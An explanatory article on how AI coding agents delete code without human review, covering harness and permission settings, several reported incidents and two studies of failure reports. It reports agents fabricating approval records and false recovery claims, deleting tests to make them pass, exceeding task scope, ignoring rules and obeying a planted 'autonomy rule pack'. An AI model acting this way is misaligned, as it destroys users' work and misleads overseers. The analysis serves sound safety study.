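# Large-scale code deletion by AI coding agents without human review

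## What does it mean for an AI agent to delete code without review?

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read and edit files and run commands, repeating these steps until it has finished a programming task. Widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor. Most jobs involve deleting some code, such as a few lines while fixing a bug or a module that a newer one has replaced, and occasionally an agent deletes thousands of files at once. An *unreviewed deletion* is a code deletion that takes effect before any person has examined it.

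The words "takes effect" are an important part of that definition. A software team usually keeps several copies of its code: one on each programmer's machine, a shared one on a server, and the one customers are using. A deletion in one copy reaches the others only when a person or an automatic process sends it on. If an agent deletes a file from a programmer's laptop unobserved, a colleague can still catch the mistake before it reaches the shared copy. Deletions from live databases and cloud servers often don't pass through such stages before taking effect.

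### Why teams delete code, and how much

Code continues to cost money after it is written. In a 2023 post on Google's testing blog, Phil Norman described a shared codebase of several billion lines in which modules and whole projects remain after they are no longer used. Programmers call code that no running program uses any more *dead code*. The automated testing system still runs the tests for it. Engineers who move the codebase to a new version of a language or library also convert the dead code, because they do not know which parts never run. Anyone trying to learn how the program works has to read past it too.

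Google estimates that its automatic deletion system, Sensenmann, has repaid its cost tens of times over in saved maintenance, though Norman adds that the investment will not make sense everywhere. Sensenmann works from build records and usage logs, not a language model. Smaller teams have usually found the time for cleanup hard to justify, but an agent that does the tedious part in minutes presumably makes it easier.

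Agents also delete code that is still in use. When an agent restructures a program, it removes working code and puts a replacement elsewhere. The removal is correct only if the replacement does the same job.

"Large-scale" can refer to the size of one change, such as a proposal that removes 50,000 lines. It can also refer to speed, since one short command can delete a directory and everything in it, whether that is ten files or ten thousand. Or it can refer to many small removals over time. Sensenmann submits more than 1,000 proposed deletions a week for code review, and by the time Norman wrote, it had removed nearly 5% of all the C++ code at Google. A huge change is hard to read, a fast command is hard to interrupt, and a thousand small proposals a week require reviewers to pay attention a thousand separate times.

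### How a coding agent acts on files

A language model only produces text, so a coding agent also needs a *harness*, an ordinary program that opens files and runs commands for the model. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes how this works in a small research prototype. The harness sends the model standing instructions, the user's task, and a record of the tools run so far with their outputs. The model's reply may contain a *tool call*, a structured request such as "read the file billing.py" or "run this command". The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the record, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or the harness reaches a fixed limit on the number of rounds.

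Before carrying out an action the agent has requested, the harness can show the user an *approval prompt*, which asks them to allow or refuse that one action. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists this step as optional, since skipping it frees the developer to work on something else. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that one session can run to hundreds of rounds, so a user who insists on approving every action may spend a long time answering prompts.

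How much a user can learn from a prompt depends on the tool. A harness has built-in tools for common operations, such as reading a file or replacing a passage in it. It performs these operations itself, so it can check which file a call will affect before allowing or refusing it. The shell tool instead passes a line of text to the computer's command interpreter, which can start any program on the machine. The harness can then check only the wording of the command, which, as Zhong and colleagues point out, doesn't determine what will happen to the files. An agent on the user's own machine also has the user's privileges, so unless something restricts it, it can delete whatever the user could.

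### The path from one machine to everybody

Most teams keep their code under *version control*, usually with a program called Git. The files on a programmer's machine are the *working copy*. A *commit* is a saved snapshot of the project that a programmer can later return to or compare with the current state (Git, *Recording Changes to the Repository*). Git tracks the files that were in the last snapshot. Other files in the same folder are untracked, and Git holds no copy of their contents. A *branch* is "a line of development" (Git glossary), so an agent can commit to its own branch without changing the main one. A *diff* is a line-by-line record of what a change adds and removes, with a minus sign before each removed line.

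To share commits, the programmer or agent *pushes* them to a server. On the hosting service GitHub, the next step is usually a *pull request*, a proposed change that waits for checks and review. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, it brings together the diff, which reviewers can comment on line by line, and the results of automated checks. The most important of these checks are the project's tests, small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with the expected ones. *Merging* then combines the branch with the main one. Finally, in *deployment*, the team installs the merged version on the machines that serve its users. Some teams deploy every merge automatically, so for them the merge is the last point at which a person can stop a deletion before it affects users.

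### Three routes of deletion

An agent usually deletes code by editing a tracked file. The model requests an edit that replaces a passage with a shorter one, or with nothing. If approval prompts are on, the user can examine the edit before it is applied. Otherwise, the user can run `git diff` afterwards to see which lines were removed. A pull request shows a reviewer the same lines, and it is normally the only one of these three checks that involves someone other than the person who started the agent.

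An agent can also remove whole files with a shell command, most often `rm`. The approval prompt then displays the command, which may reveal little about what will be deleted. `rm -r old/` names a directory but not its contents. `make clean` runs whatever removal steps are in the project's build file, so a user who has never opened that file doesn't know what the command will delete. If the deleted files were tracked, Git lists them as deleted and the diff contains every lost line. If they were untracked or outside the project, there is no diff, and the approval prompt was the user's only chance to review the deletion. Unlike `rm`, Git's own removal command, `git rm`, refuses to remove a file with uncommitted changes unless the user forces it.

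An agent can also delete *persistent state* outside the source code: databases, storage volumes and running cloud infrastructure. It does this through the same shell, or through a tool connected to the provider's interface. One line in the database language SQL removes a table and all its records. Whether anyone can review a deletion first depends on the software between the agent and the resource. Terraform, a program from the company HashiCorp, creates and destroys cloud resources according to a written configuration. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that the program draws up a plan of the operations, then waits for the user to approve it. The `-auto-approve` option skips this approval for all operations, including deletions. HashiCorp advises people who use the option in automation to produce a plan and review it beforehand. A deletion command sent directly to a database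 has no planning stage unless someone has built one.

Edits to code can also destroy persistent state. A Terraform configuration is a set of text files, normally tracked in Git. If an agent deletes the dozen lines that describe a production database, the diff is small, but the next `terraform apply` proposes to destroy the database, so a reviewer who looks only at the line count will underestimate the change.

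### Settings that take the person out

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the program stops for approval before most edits and shell commands. The `acceptEdits` mode allows file edits and a few file commands, including `rm`, without approval as long as they stay inside the working directory. Anthropic recommends it to people who would rather read the diff afterwards than approve each edit. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user, but it doesn't review most edits to files in the working directory. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise, so by default a machine does most of the reviewing in those sessions.

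The classifier's default rules depend partly on where a deletion would take effect. They block an agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session and from merging a pull request that no human has approved. But they allow pushes to the repository's main branch, so a deletion can reach the whole team without a pull request unless the server's own rules prevent it.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends different permissions depending on whether a folder is under version control. In a version-controlled folder, it recommends a preset that lets it edit files and run commands without asking, but requires approval to edit outside the workspace or use the network. In other folders, it recommends read-only access. A *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach, enforces the boundary. Users can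 have a reviewer agent handle the remaining approval requests or turn the prompts off. An option nicknamed `--yolo`, which OpenAI labels "not recommended", removes both the prompts and the sandbox.

All of these settings concern the agent's own session, but a team can also automate the later step of merging. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes a feature that merges a pull request once all *required* reviews and checks have passed. Once a repository allows the feature, anyone with permission to change the repository can turn it on for a given pull request. If the rules require an approving review, someone still has to approve the change, and auto-merge only removes the need to merge it by hand. But if the rules require only passing tests, the tests are the only check on a deletion before it is merged. Tests fail only when a deletion breaks something they cover, and an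 agent removing a module will often remove the module's tests in the same change.

No single setting is enough to let a deletion reach users without review. A team can turn off every approval prompt for its agents and still have a colleague read each pull request. Another team may combine automatic approval, automatic merging based on tests alone, and automatic deployment, each a sensible convenience when it was proposed, and end up with nobody reviewing changes before they ship.

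### A small example

A hypothetical web shop's repository contains `vouchers.py`, a 200-line module for paper gift vouchers, which the shop stopped selling two years ago. A programmer creates a branch called `remove-vouchers` and tells a coding agent to delete the voucher code if nothing uses it. The model requests a search for the module's name, and the harness returns no matches elsewhere in the repository. The model then requests `git rm vouchers.py`, a commit, a push and a pull request. The main branch still contains the file because the pull request has not been merged.

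The diff consists of 200 lines, each with a minus sign, and no additions. The tests pass. A colleague opens the pull request and remembers something that no search of this repository could have turned up: once a year the accounts department runs a script, stored elsewhere, that loads `vouchers.py` to value the vouchers customers have not yet redeemed. She switches to the branch and types one command:

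```
git restore --source=main vouchers.py
```

According to Git's manual, the `--source` option specifies the commit, branch or tag to restore contents from. All 200 deleted lines are back, one more commit records their return, and nobody outside the branch lost any code.

Now suppose the repository merges changes automatically when tests pass. The module disappears from the main branch a few minutes after the agent finishes, and the accounts department finds out in January. One command can still restore it, using an earlier commit as the source instead of `main`, but somebody first has to work out what was deleted and when. If the agent had also deleted the table of unredeemed vouchers from the shop's live database, no diff would list the lost records. `git restore` could not recover them, so the shop would need a backup.

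## What has happened when agents deleted code on a large scale?

Most known cases became public when a developer who had lost files posted about the loss on Reddit, X or GitHub. News sites then repeated the post, so several articles about an incident may all rely on one person's account. OpenAI has confirmed that its GPT-5.6 model deleted some users' files in July 2026, but the other cases here depend largely on users' reports. The widely reported accidents at Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club mainly destroyed live databases rather than code.

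### A 340-file pull request

In May 2026 a developer asked an agent running Google's Gemini 3.5 to close authentication gaps in a live web application, where the server carried out requests without properly checking who had sent them. The job required changing about 70 lines across eight functions in three files, according to Yellow's *Gemini Broke A Live Portal For 33 Minutes, Deleted 28,745 Code Lines*. The agent opened a pull request that touched 340 files, adding about 400 lines and removing 28,745. Löw (2026), in *Gemini Deletes 30,000 Lines of Production Code in Autonomous AI Incident*, reports that the deletions included unrelated template files for an online shop, and that the agent also added a migration script nobody had asked for.

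The agent was following instructions from an npm package, a bundle of third-party code of the kind JavaScript programmers routinely install. Löw says the package added rules to the repository that told the agent to skip human approval, deploy successful builds to production automatically, retry failed deployments without asking, and change its own rule files when necessary. She calls the package manipulated and says its branding imitated Antigravity, Google's coding tool. *Incident 1673* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of reported AI failures, describes it more neutrally as a third-party "autonomy rule pack". A developer might install such a pack on purpose, to be interrupted less often, but neither description establishes whether this developer did.

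A second commit took the portal down. It changed a routing setting in Firebase, Google's platform for hosting web applications, so that visitors' requests went to a service that did not exist. The service name was in the correct format, so a format check alone would not have caught the error. The portal returned "not found" errors for 33 minutes, until administrators manually restored the version from before the agent's changes.

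The deletion of the 28,745 lines and the outage therefore had different causes. The deletions were in a pull request, where someone could have read them, and it is unclear from Löw's account whether that pull request reached the live site. The outage came from a change to one setting, which would have been easy to overlook in a diff of any length.

After the rollback, the agent reported that it had restored the site and rerouted the traffic, but it cited a deployment that engineers had already cancelled. It had also added consultation logs and a post-mortem to the repository that falsely recorded that an internal process had reviewed and approved the destructive changes. When the developer asked about the files, the agent replied that it had fabricated them to satisfy automated rules that require such documents before a deployment. A model's explanation of its earlier output is weak evidence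 about the cause, but this one is plausible because an automatic check for an approval document may pass even if nobody approved anything. The false records could also have misled colleagues into believing that the changes had been reviewed.

All of this comes from one developer's post in r/Bard, a Reddit community. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 20 May 2026 and notes that Google had not independently verified it. GitHub displays line and file counts like these on pull requests, which makes them easier to believe, but they are weaker evidence than an outsider's inspection of the repository would be.

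### 3,421 lines in a debugging session

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), which collects problems that users reported on GitHub, cites a smaller case in which an agent deleted 3,421 lines of functional code during an extended debugging session. Most bug fixes change few lines, so a deletion of this size would be hard to justify as part of one.

Al Hasan and Biswas rate the severity of failures from 1 to 5. A 4 is a severe failure that people can recover from with extensive manual work, and a 5 is immediate, irreversible harm. They use this deletion as an example of a 5, which implies that the developer did not get the code back. Git could have restored the lines if they had been committed, so much of the code was probably new and had never been committed. Programmers often wait until they have fixed a bug before committing, so long debugging sessions tend to leave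 code uncommitted.

Public issues often leave out the exact prompt, as Al Hasan and Biswas point out, so it is hard to tell from them what a developer had asked for or allowed. Al Hasan and two other annotators read the candidate issues by hand and discarded setup errors and ordinary bugs. This makes the collection more reliable than a random sample of complaints, but the annotators relied on what users had written and did not examine the users' machines.

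Another issue in the collection resembles the false recovery report in the Gemini case. A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying existing code, but the agent changed a configuration file anyway. When the developer objected, the agent reported that it had reverted the change and that the diff was clean, but the modification was still in the file. A developer can check such a claim in seconds by running `git diff` instead of relying on the agent's description.

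### A request to move some files

In the remaining cases, the agents deleted files directly, without a pull request. The earliest was in July 2025, when Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line coding agent. He said he was experimenting with "vibe coding", or having a model write a program while paying little attention to the code. He asked the agent to move the files from his earlier coding work with Claude. According to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which relays a Mashable report, Gupta said that the agent hallucinated (generated false statements as if they were fact) during the task and then deleted code. Its output afterwards included "I have failed you completely and catastrophically".

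An agent that makes a false assumption about a destination folder can destroy files by moving them, without running any deletion command. A move removes each file from its old location, so it is safe only if the file arrives at the new one. If the destination folder does not exist, or already contains a file of the same name, some move commands rename or overwrite files instead. A safeguard that checks only for `rm` would miss this kind of loss.

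Gupta posted his account on GitHub under his own name, so people could question him about it. It is still one user's account, and the agent's apology adds little evidence, because a language model can produce an apology that suits the conversation without any reliable record of what happened on the disk.

### The deleted home directories

On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory, which holds a user's documents, settings and projects. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) summarises his report. He had given GPT-5.6 Sol a cleanup task in Codex's Ultra mode, which allows a high degree of autonomy. The main agent started a sub-agent to review the work, and the sub-agent ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, which deletes the directory and its contents without asking for confirmation. Shumer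 stopped the process before it had deleted everything.

Several days later Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, said that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of this kind. His explanation, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, involves an *environment variable*, a named value that programs on a computer can look up. The variable `HOME` contains the location of the user's home directory. Many programs store their settings there, so someone who wants to test a program without touching the real settings can point `HOME` at a temporary folder and delete that folder afterwards. Here is a made-up example:

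```
export HOME=/tmp/scratch
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line changes the variable, and the second deletes the folder the variable points to. If both lines run in the same shell session, the second deletes only the temporary folder. But if the harness starts a new session for each command, the second line uses the original value and deletes the real home directory. The same thing happens if the model writes out the old path instead of using the variable. Either error would produce what Sottiaux described, where the model tried to override `HOME` and then deleted the real directory by "an honest mistake".

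Sottiaux said the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no second model reviewing risky actions. But in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, he wrote that OpenAI did not want this behaviour even in full-access mode. He also said that it happened "extremely rarely", but nobody outside the company can calculate a rate without knowing the number of sessions in which Codex had full access.

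When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it warned in the model's system card, which describes its testing, that the model could look for workarounds and carry out destructive actions instead of asking the user, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Prompts that told the model to be especially persistent made this more likely. This behavior may not have caused the July deletions, because a destructive workaround is a step the model takes to get past an obstacle, while Sottiaux described a cleanup command with the wrong target. His explanation also doesn't obviously account for the production database that the engineer Bruno Lemos said GPT-5.6 had deleted a few days after Shumer's loss. Lemos had earlier defended the model and blamed the user's configuration, as Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* reports.

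By 20 August OpenAI had changed Codex to check the target of a deletion before carrying it out, and had closed a path by which users could enter full-access mode unintentionally, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a consultancy's summary of reporting by The Decoder. Another second-hand summary, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system environment variables and gave the models further safety training.

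Codex users reported similar losses both before and after GPT-5.6. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of GPT-5.4 described asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder. Codex began deleting the whole C: drive instead, and the user noticed only when errors appeared for files it lacked permission to remove. The user lost about 700 GB. A later post in the same thread says that a friend's Documents folder on a Mac emptied on 22 September 2026, the day the friend first installed and used the Codex app. According to the post, the session log showed that Codex did not have full access. If Codex emptied the folder, that detail would matter a great deal because OpenAI's explanation centres on full access, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it did. Users sometimes blame the wrong program, as did one who accused Claude Code of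 repeatedly wiping uncommitted changes and later traced the problem to a tool of his own.

Agents from other companies have made the same kind of error. In December 2025 Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac with the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. Willison (2025) quoted the command from an analysis of the user's log. The first three items in it are ordinary folder names, but `~/` is shorthand for the home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes another loss to a "variable collision".

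In the most recent report, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the GitHub user lasertiger says that Codex, running the newer GPT-6 Sol, damaged systemd, the software that starts and manages a Linux machine's other programs, at a cost of more than $10,000. This is a user's claim about a running machine, and it doesn't say that any source code was lost.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

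In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* took the figures from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The agent was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. It completed most of the work, but deleted the files while rebuilding a testing environment, a separate folder in which programmers can run the software without affecting the live project. SC Media UK doesn't say which permissions the developer had granted.

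The testing environment contained *junctions*. A junction is an entry in a Windows folder that looks like another folder but holds no files of its own, and instead points to a folder elsewhere on the computer. Junctions let a test use the project's real data without a second copy. In this made-up layout, `data` is a junction:

```
test-env\
    run_tests.py
    data\    ->    C:\project\data
```

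A program can safely clear out `test-env` by deleting the script and the junction and leaving `C:\project\data` alone. A program that treats the junction as an ordinary folder will open it and delete all the project's real files inside. SC Media UK reports that the agent made this mistake. A developer who saw the command beforehand might well have approved it, because the path in it may have named only the testing environment.

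The agent also damaged the project's Git repository. Git keeps a project's history in a hidden folder, normally in the same directory as the code. SC Media UK says the damage made the file history unrecoverable, so the developer could not restore the files from an earlier commit. People on Reddit criticised the developer for having no remote backup. A deletion on the local disk would not have affected a copy of the commits on a server such as GitHub.

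SC Media UK cites TechRadar as its source, so it does not independently confirm the story, and it includes no statement from Anthropic. Exact figures such as 48,218 files and 103 seconds suggest that the developer had a log, but they are difficult for anyone else to check because the original post is gone. The mechanism is credible, since programs that delete folders have long had errors caused by mishandling links of this kind.

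### Who could have stopped these deletions

Of these cases, only the May 2026 Gemini change clearly put its deletions in a pull request. A reviewer could have rejected it without reading all 28,745 removed lines, because a list of 340 files was plainly wrong for a task involving only three. But the repository had rules requiring the agent to bypass approval, so review depended on someone else enforcing it. The 3,421 lines were also source code, and a diff could have shown them if the developer had committed the earlier version and checked the changes before continuing.

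Gemini CLI, GPT-5.6 and the Claude Code agent of September 2026 removed files directly. Of the three users affected, only Shumer mentions interrupting the deletion, and he still lost most of his home directory. Claude Code deleted about 470 files per second on average. A person who took ten seconds to react would have lost about 4,700 files, so in practice a command like this has to be stopped before it starts.

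An approval prompt would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. Shumer would probably have recognised `/Users/mattsdevbox` as his home directory. A careful reader might have noticed the `~/` at the end of the December 2025 command, though it is easy to miss after three harmless folder names. The developer would have caught the junction error only by knowing that the testing environment contained links and that the agent's deletion method would follow them.

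The number of files involved is a poor guide to the damage. *claude code ate my repo* (spikelab) describes a developer who noticed an unusually high number next to the source control icon in an editor. A commit, probably made with Claude's involvement, had removed 876 files containing 181,122 lines from Git's tracking and left only seven files tracked. That is more than six times as many lines as in the Gemini pull request, but the files were still on the disk and the commit history was intact, so the developer could add them back.

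## How often do agents delete what they should keep, and why?

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often coding agents delete things they should have kept. The best evidence is two collections of public complaints and two sets of laboratory tests. The complaints help explain what goes wrong, but they can't show how often it happens, because users rarely post about sessions that went well. The tests give rates, but only for tasks that researchers designed.

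### 290 reports of agents misusing files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most of them (205) are GitHub issues, which are public threads where users report problems with a program. The others come from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and any case where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but these numbers depend on how many people use each tool and where they complain, so they don't show which is safer.

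The researchers classed 158 of the reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, where someone demonstrated a working attack, and 83 as weaknesses, where someone pointed out a flaw with no demonstrated effect yet. Their damage figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each figure also excludes reports that didn't give the relevant information.

Overwriting files was the most common kind of damage (44%), followed by deleting them (39%) and leaking passwords and other secrets (17%). Overwriting can destroy as much code as deletion, since an agent that replaces a working file with an empty one removes everything in it. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached files outside the project, including system files and personal documents.

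The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the reports that describe its reaction to the damage. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In 21% of these reports the agent recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it made false statements about what had happened, such as presenting invented test results. Users who rely on the agent to report a wrong deletion will therefore often not hear about it.

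Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, while 10% noticed later and 8% did not notice at all. The 83% figure is probably too high for code deletions, because people can't report a deletion they never notice. The unnoticed cases were mostly credential thefts that security researchers uncovered, and few people look for missing code in the same way. Zhong and colleagues point out that a code deletion can be hard to spot when an error disappears along with the code.

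In 31% of the reports that give an outcome, the user could easily undo the damage, for example with a single Git command. Another 29% required substantial work, such as restoring from backups. In the remaining 40%, work was permanently lost. The loss was total in 23% and partial in 17%, for example when the user had not yet committed some of the work. These shares probably overstate how severe the damage usually is, because people who can quickly restore a file have little reason to report the deletion.

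The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. Small differences between the percentages are therefore weak evidence of real differences.

### 547 failures on GitHub

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 GitHub issues from 13 repositories, including Claude Code's. They used voting among three language models to select 789 issues that seemed to describe a safety failure, and human annotators confirmed 547 of these. In two trial rounds, the annotators' labels matched the lead author's almost perfectly, so the categories are fairly consistent. However, nobody read the roughly 15,800 issues that the models rejected, which may include some real failures.

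Of the 547 failures, 134 (24.5%) were destructive operations, in which an agent permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation. The only larger category was 221 failures in which an agent broke an explicit instruction or constraint. A failure can belong to both categories. Al Hasan and Biswas also reviewed 185 research papers on the safety of code-writing models, none of which covered destructive operations.

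On the five-point severity scale, the annotators gave 150 failures a 5 and 176 a 4, so nearly 60% were severe or irreversible. They recorded data loss in 170 issues. People are more likely to file an issue about a severe failure than a minor one, so severe failures presumably make up a smaller share of all failures.

Over 65% of the failures happened while an agent was fixing a bug or setting up and configuring software. Bug fixing accounts for 77 destructive operations and setup for 65. These add up to more than the total of 134, presumably because some issues involved both tasks. Requests for documentation produced only 46 failures of any kind, and requests to optimise code produced 18. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the danger increases with an agent's power to change things. This is plausible, but the counts alone don't establish it, because programmers may ask agents to fix bugs far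 more often than they ask for documentation.

The severity ratings are better evidence for their conclusion because they compare failures within each task. About 65% of the bug-fixing failures and 68% of the setup failures were rated 4 or 5, while more than half of the documentation and optimisation failures were rated 3 or lower. A task's popularity alone would not produce this difference.

The annotators used three labels for misleading reports from agents. *Deception*, with 86 issues, means an agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. *Fabrication*, with 53, means it also produced false evidence, such as a made-up test log. *False assurance*, with 50, means it confidently presented flawed or unchecked work as sound. Together the labels cover at most about 35% of the 547 failures (189 issues), and less if some issues have more than one label. The names describe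 what the agents wrote and do not imply that a model intended to mislead anyone.

A separate breakdown by task is harder to trust because it lists 60 cases of fabrication in bug fixing alone, more than the 53 in the main count.

False reports make wrong deletions harder to find. In one issue, a developer told an agent to keep the existing structure of a program's data collection code. The agent rewrote the code anyway. When the program crashed, the agent explained the crash with a false account of the project's Git history.

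### How wrong deletions happen

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports, including the 83 without demonstrated harm. They found that the model was a contributing cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105. The table lists the more specific causes they identified, and one report can appear in several rows.

| Part of the system | What went wrong | Reports |
|---|---|---|
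| Model | Pursued a different goal from the user's | 76 |
| Model | Went beyond the scope of the task | 50 |
| Model | Ignored an instruction | 38 |
| Model | Lost an instruction when a long session was shortened | 28 |
| Model | Used a tool or command incorrectly | 27 |
| Model | Followed instructions planted by an attacker | 21 |
| Harness | Had fixed permissions that were too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
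| Harness | Restricted its built-in tools but not equivalent shell commands | 77 |
| Harness | Judged a command by its wording and missed its effect | 52 |
| Harness | Had a sandbox that blocked normal work or left important files exposed | 41 |
| User | Approved all actions in advance | 80 |
| User | Approved a command whose effect the prompt did not show | 31 |

A single event can count against both the model and the harness, so the harness's high total doesn't mean that harnesses start most wrong deletions. For instance, the researchers cite a report of a command with a quoting mistake that wiped an entire drive both as a model error and as an example of an agent getting around a block on deletion. The 83 weaknesses probably also raise the harness's total, since many are likely to be complaints about gaps in guardrails.

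In a sample of 15 issues, Al Hasan and Biswas attributed nine to the model and six to the harness, the software around it. That sample is too small to establish which kind of fault is more common, and public reports rarely include a full record of what happened inside the agent.

#### Deleting code makes an error disappear

Suppose a project has 120 tests, three of which fail, and a programmer asks an agent to make the tests pass. The agent could find and repair the fault in the program, which may take many steps, or it could delete the three tests. The harness would then run the rest and return "117 passed" to the model, with no failures. This would look like a successful repair unless someone noticed that the total had dropped.

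The same shortcut works on the program itself. If the code that checks whether a customer entered a valid date produces an error, deleting that code removes the error, but the program then accepts invalid dates.

Al Hasan and Biswas identified this kind of shortcut in 122 of their 547 failures. They call it *reward exploitation*, in which an agent achieves a measurable sign of success without doing the job. One agent, asked to resolve data type mismatches, commented out the validation code so that it no longer ran and left notes about fixing it later. A count of deleted files would have missed this change because the text was still in the file.

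The term suggests that the behaviour comes from how companies train the models. That may be right, but these reports are GitHub issues, which show only what the agent did, so they can't confirm the cause.

#### A whole file comes back as a stub

Zhong and colleagues found agents overwriting source files with stubs (code that has the right name but does no real work), cutting files to zero bytes, and replacing real content with generated data.

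A stub can arise from the way an agent edits files. Claude Code and Gemini CLI each have one tool that replaces a passage and another that writes a complete file. If the model uses the second tool to change ten lines of a 900-line file, it has to reproduce the other 890 correctly. In a chat it might reasonably abbreviate them, because a person reading the answer would understand. The harness saves exactly what it receives, so the file might end up containing this:

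```python
def total_price(basket):
    # existing discount rules stay the same
    pass
```

In Python, `pass` means "do nothing". The discount rules are gone, but the file and the function still exist, so the shop's website may start normally. The loss shows up only when the code has to calculate a price, either in a test or for a customer.

The agent that made the 3,421-line deletion described earlier also added 555 lines of non-functional replacement code over eight hours. The user reported that 23 days of development had been compromised.

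#### The task grows

An agent may understand a request but apply it too broadly. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. Another agent was trying to fix a missing header (a file of declarations that a compiler needs) and removed the whole toolchain (the programs used to build the software). Other agents deleted files that users had asked them to archive or rename. The researchers classify these last cases as pursuing a different goal, though that differs only slightly from applying a request too broadly.

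Permissions can outlast the task they were granted for. A user turned off Cursor's delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Leaving the protection on would have blocked the cleanup, so the user needed a permission that covered only the duplicates.

Wrong information about the project can have a similar effect. In an issue that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, an agent relied on eight-day-old notes instead of examining the current code. It concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild something that already existed. The agent later wrote that it would have broken the live system "confidently". No code was lost, but the plan would have looked reasonable to anyone who had only the old notes.

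#### An instruction is ignored or lost

Users often try to prevent deletions by writing a rule, such as "never remove anything in the `legacy` folder". The harness includes the rule in the *context*, the text it sends to the model in each round, but the model may still break it. One agent explained that it would concentrate on the problem and "skip the step of checking the rules". Like the apologies described earlier, this explanation is weak evidence about what happened inside the model, but it is easy to verify that the rule was broken.

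In 244 of the 547 failures in Al Hasan and Biswas, the agent gave an explicit constraint less weight than the main task, which made this the most common contributing factor. They attribute it to the model's internal attention mechanism, which cannot be observed directly in GitHub issues.

A rule can also disappear from the context. The record of a session grows with every command and file, but a model can only process a limited amount of text at once. When the record gets too long, the harness *compacts* it, replacing older parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out the rule about the `legacy` folder, the model can no longer follow it. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone would not solve this. The harness would have to preserve the rule or send it again.

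Al Hasan and Biswas call it *contextual forgetting* when agents lose track of the state of the work and override earlier constraints. It may have become less common, as the monthly number of cases fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. They suggest that models with longer contexts could be the reason, but they could not check this because many issues do not record which version the user had.

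In a few cases the user refused permission and still lost code. One developer was building a filter to stop people from registering offensive usernames, so the code needed a list of offensive words. Claude Code treated the list as prohibited content and deleted it, even though the developer reported selecting "No". If this account is accurate, the model misjudged the list, but the harness also failed, because a refusal should block any edit the model attempts.

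#### The command has the wrong target

Sometimes the agent has the right intention and writes the wrong command. In this made-up example, a programmer wants to delete a folder called `shop backup`:

```
rm -rf /home/ana/shop backup
rm -rf "/home/ana/shop backup"
```

The first command is wrong because the shell treats the space as a gap between two names. The command therefore deletes the folder `/home/ana/shop`, which contains the real project, and anything called `backup` in the current folder. The quotation marks in the second command make the shell treat the whole path as one name.

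Zhong and colleagues cite a real report in which an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell expanded `~` to the path of the home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. Writing `./~` would have specified the file in the current folder.

These mistakes account for only 27 of the 290 reports, but they can be among the most destructive because the damage isn't limited to files related to the task. People made the same mistakes in shells long before coding agents existed, but a person usually types a few such commands in a day, while an agent may issue hundreds in a session.

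#### Nobody stops the command

A wrong command does damage only if the harness runs it. An agent that can't delete a file with a built-in tool may be able to use `rm`. If a filter blocks `rm`, the agent can call a programming language's deletion function. Trying another method when one fails is normal problem-solving, so the agent need not be trying to evade the restrictions.

Users contributed mainly by approving everything in advance, and less often by approving a prompt that told them too little.

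An outsider can also cause a wrong deletion by planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as a project file or a web page. Zhong and colleagues found such attacks in 21 reports, though their examples mainly involve stolen secrets and access to the machine. Third-party instructions can also tell an agent to skip approval, as the rule pack in the May 2026 Gemini case did.

### Why the complaints don't give a rate

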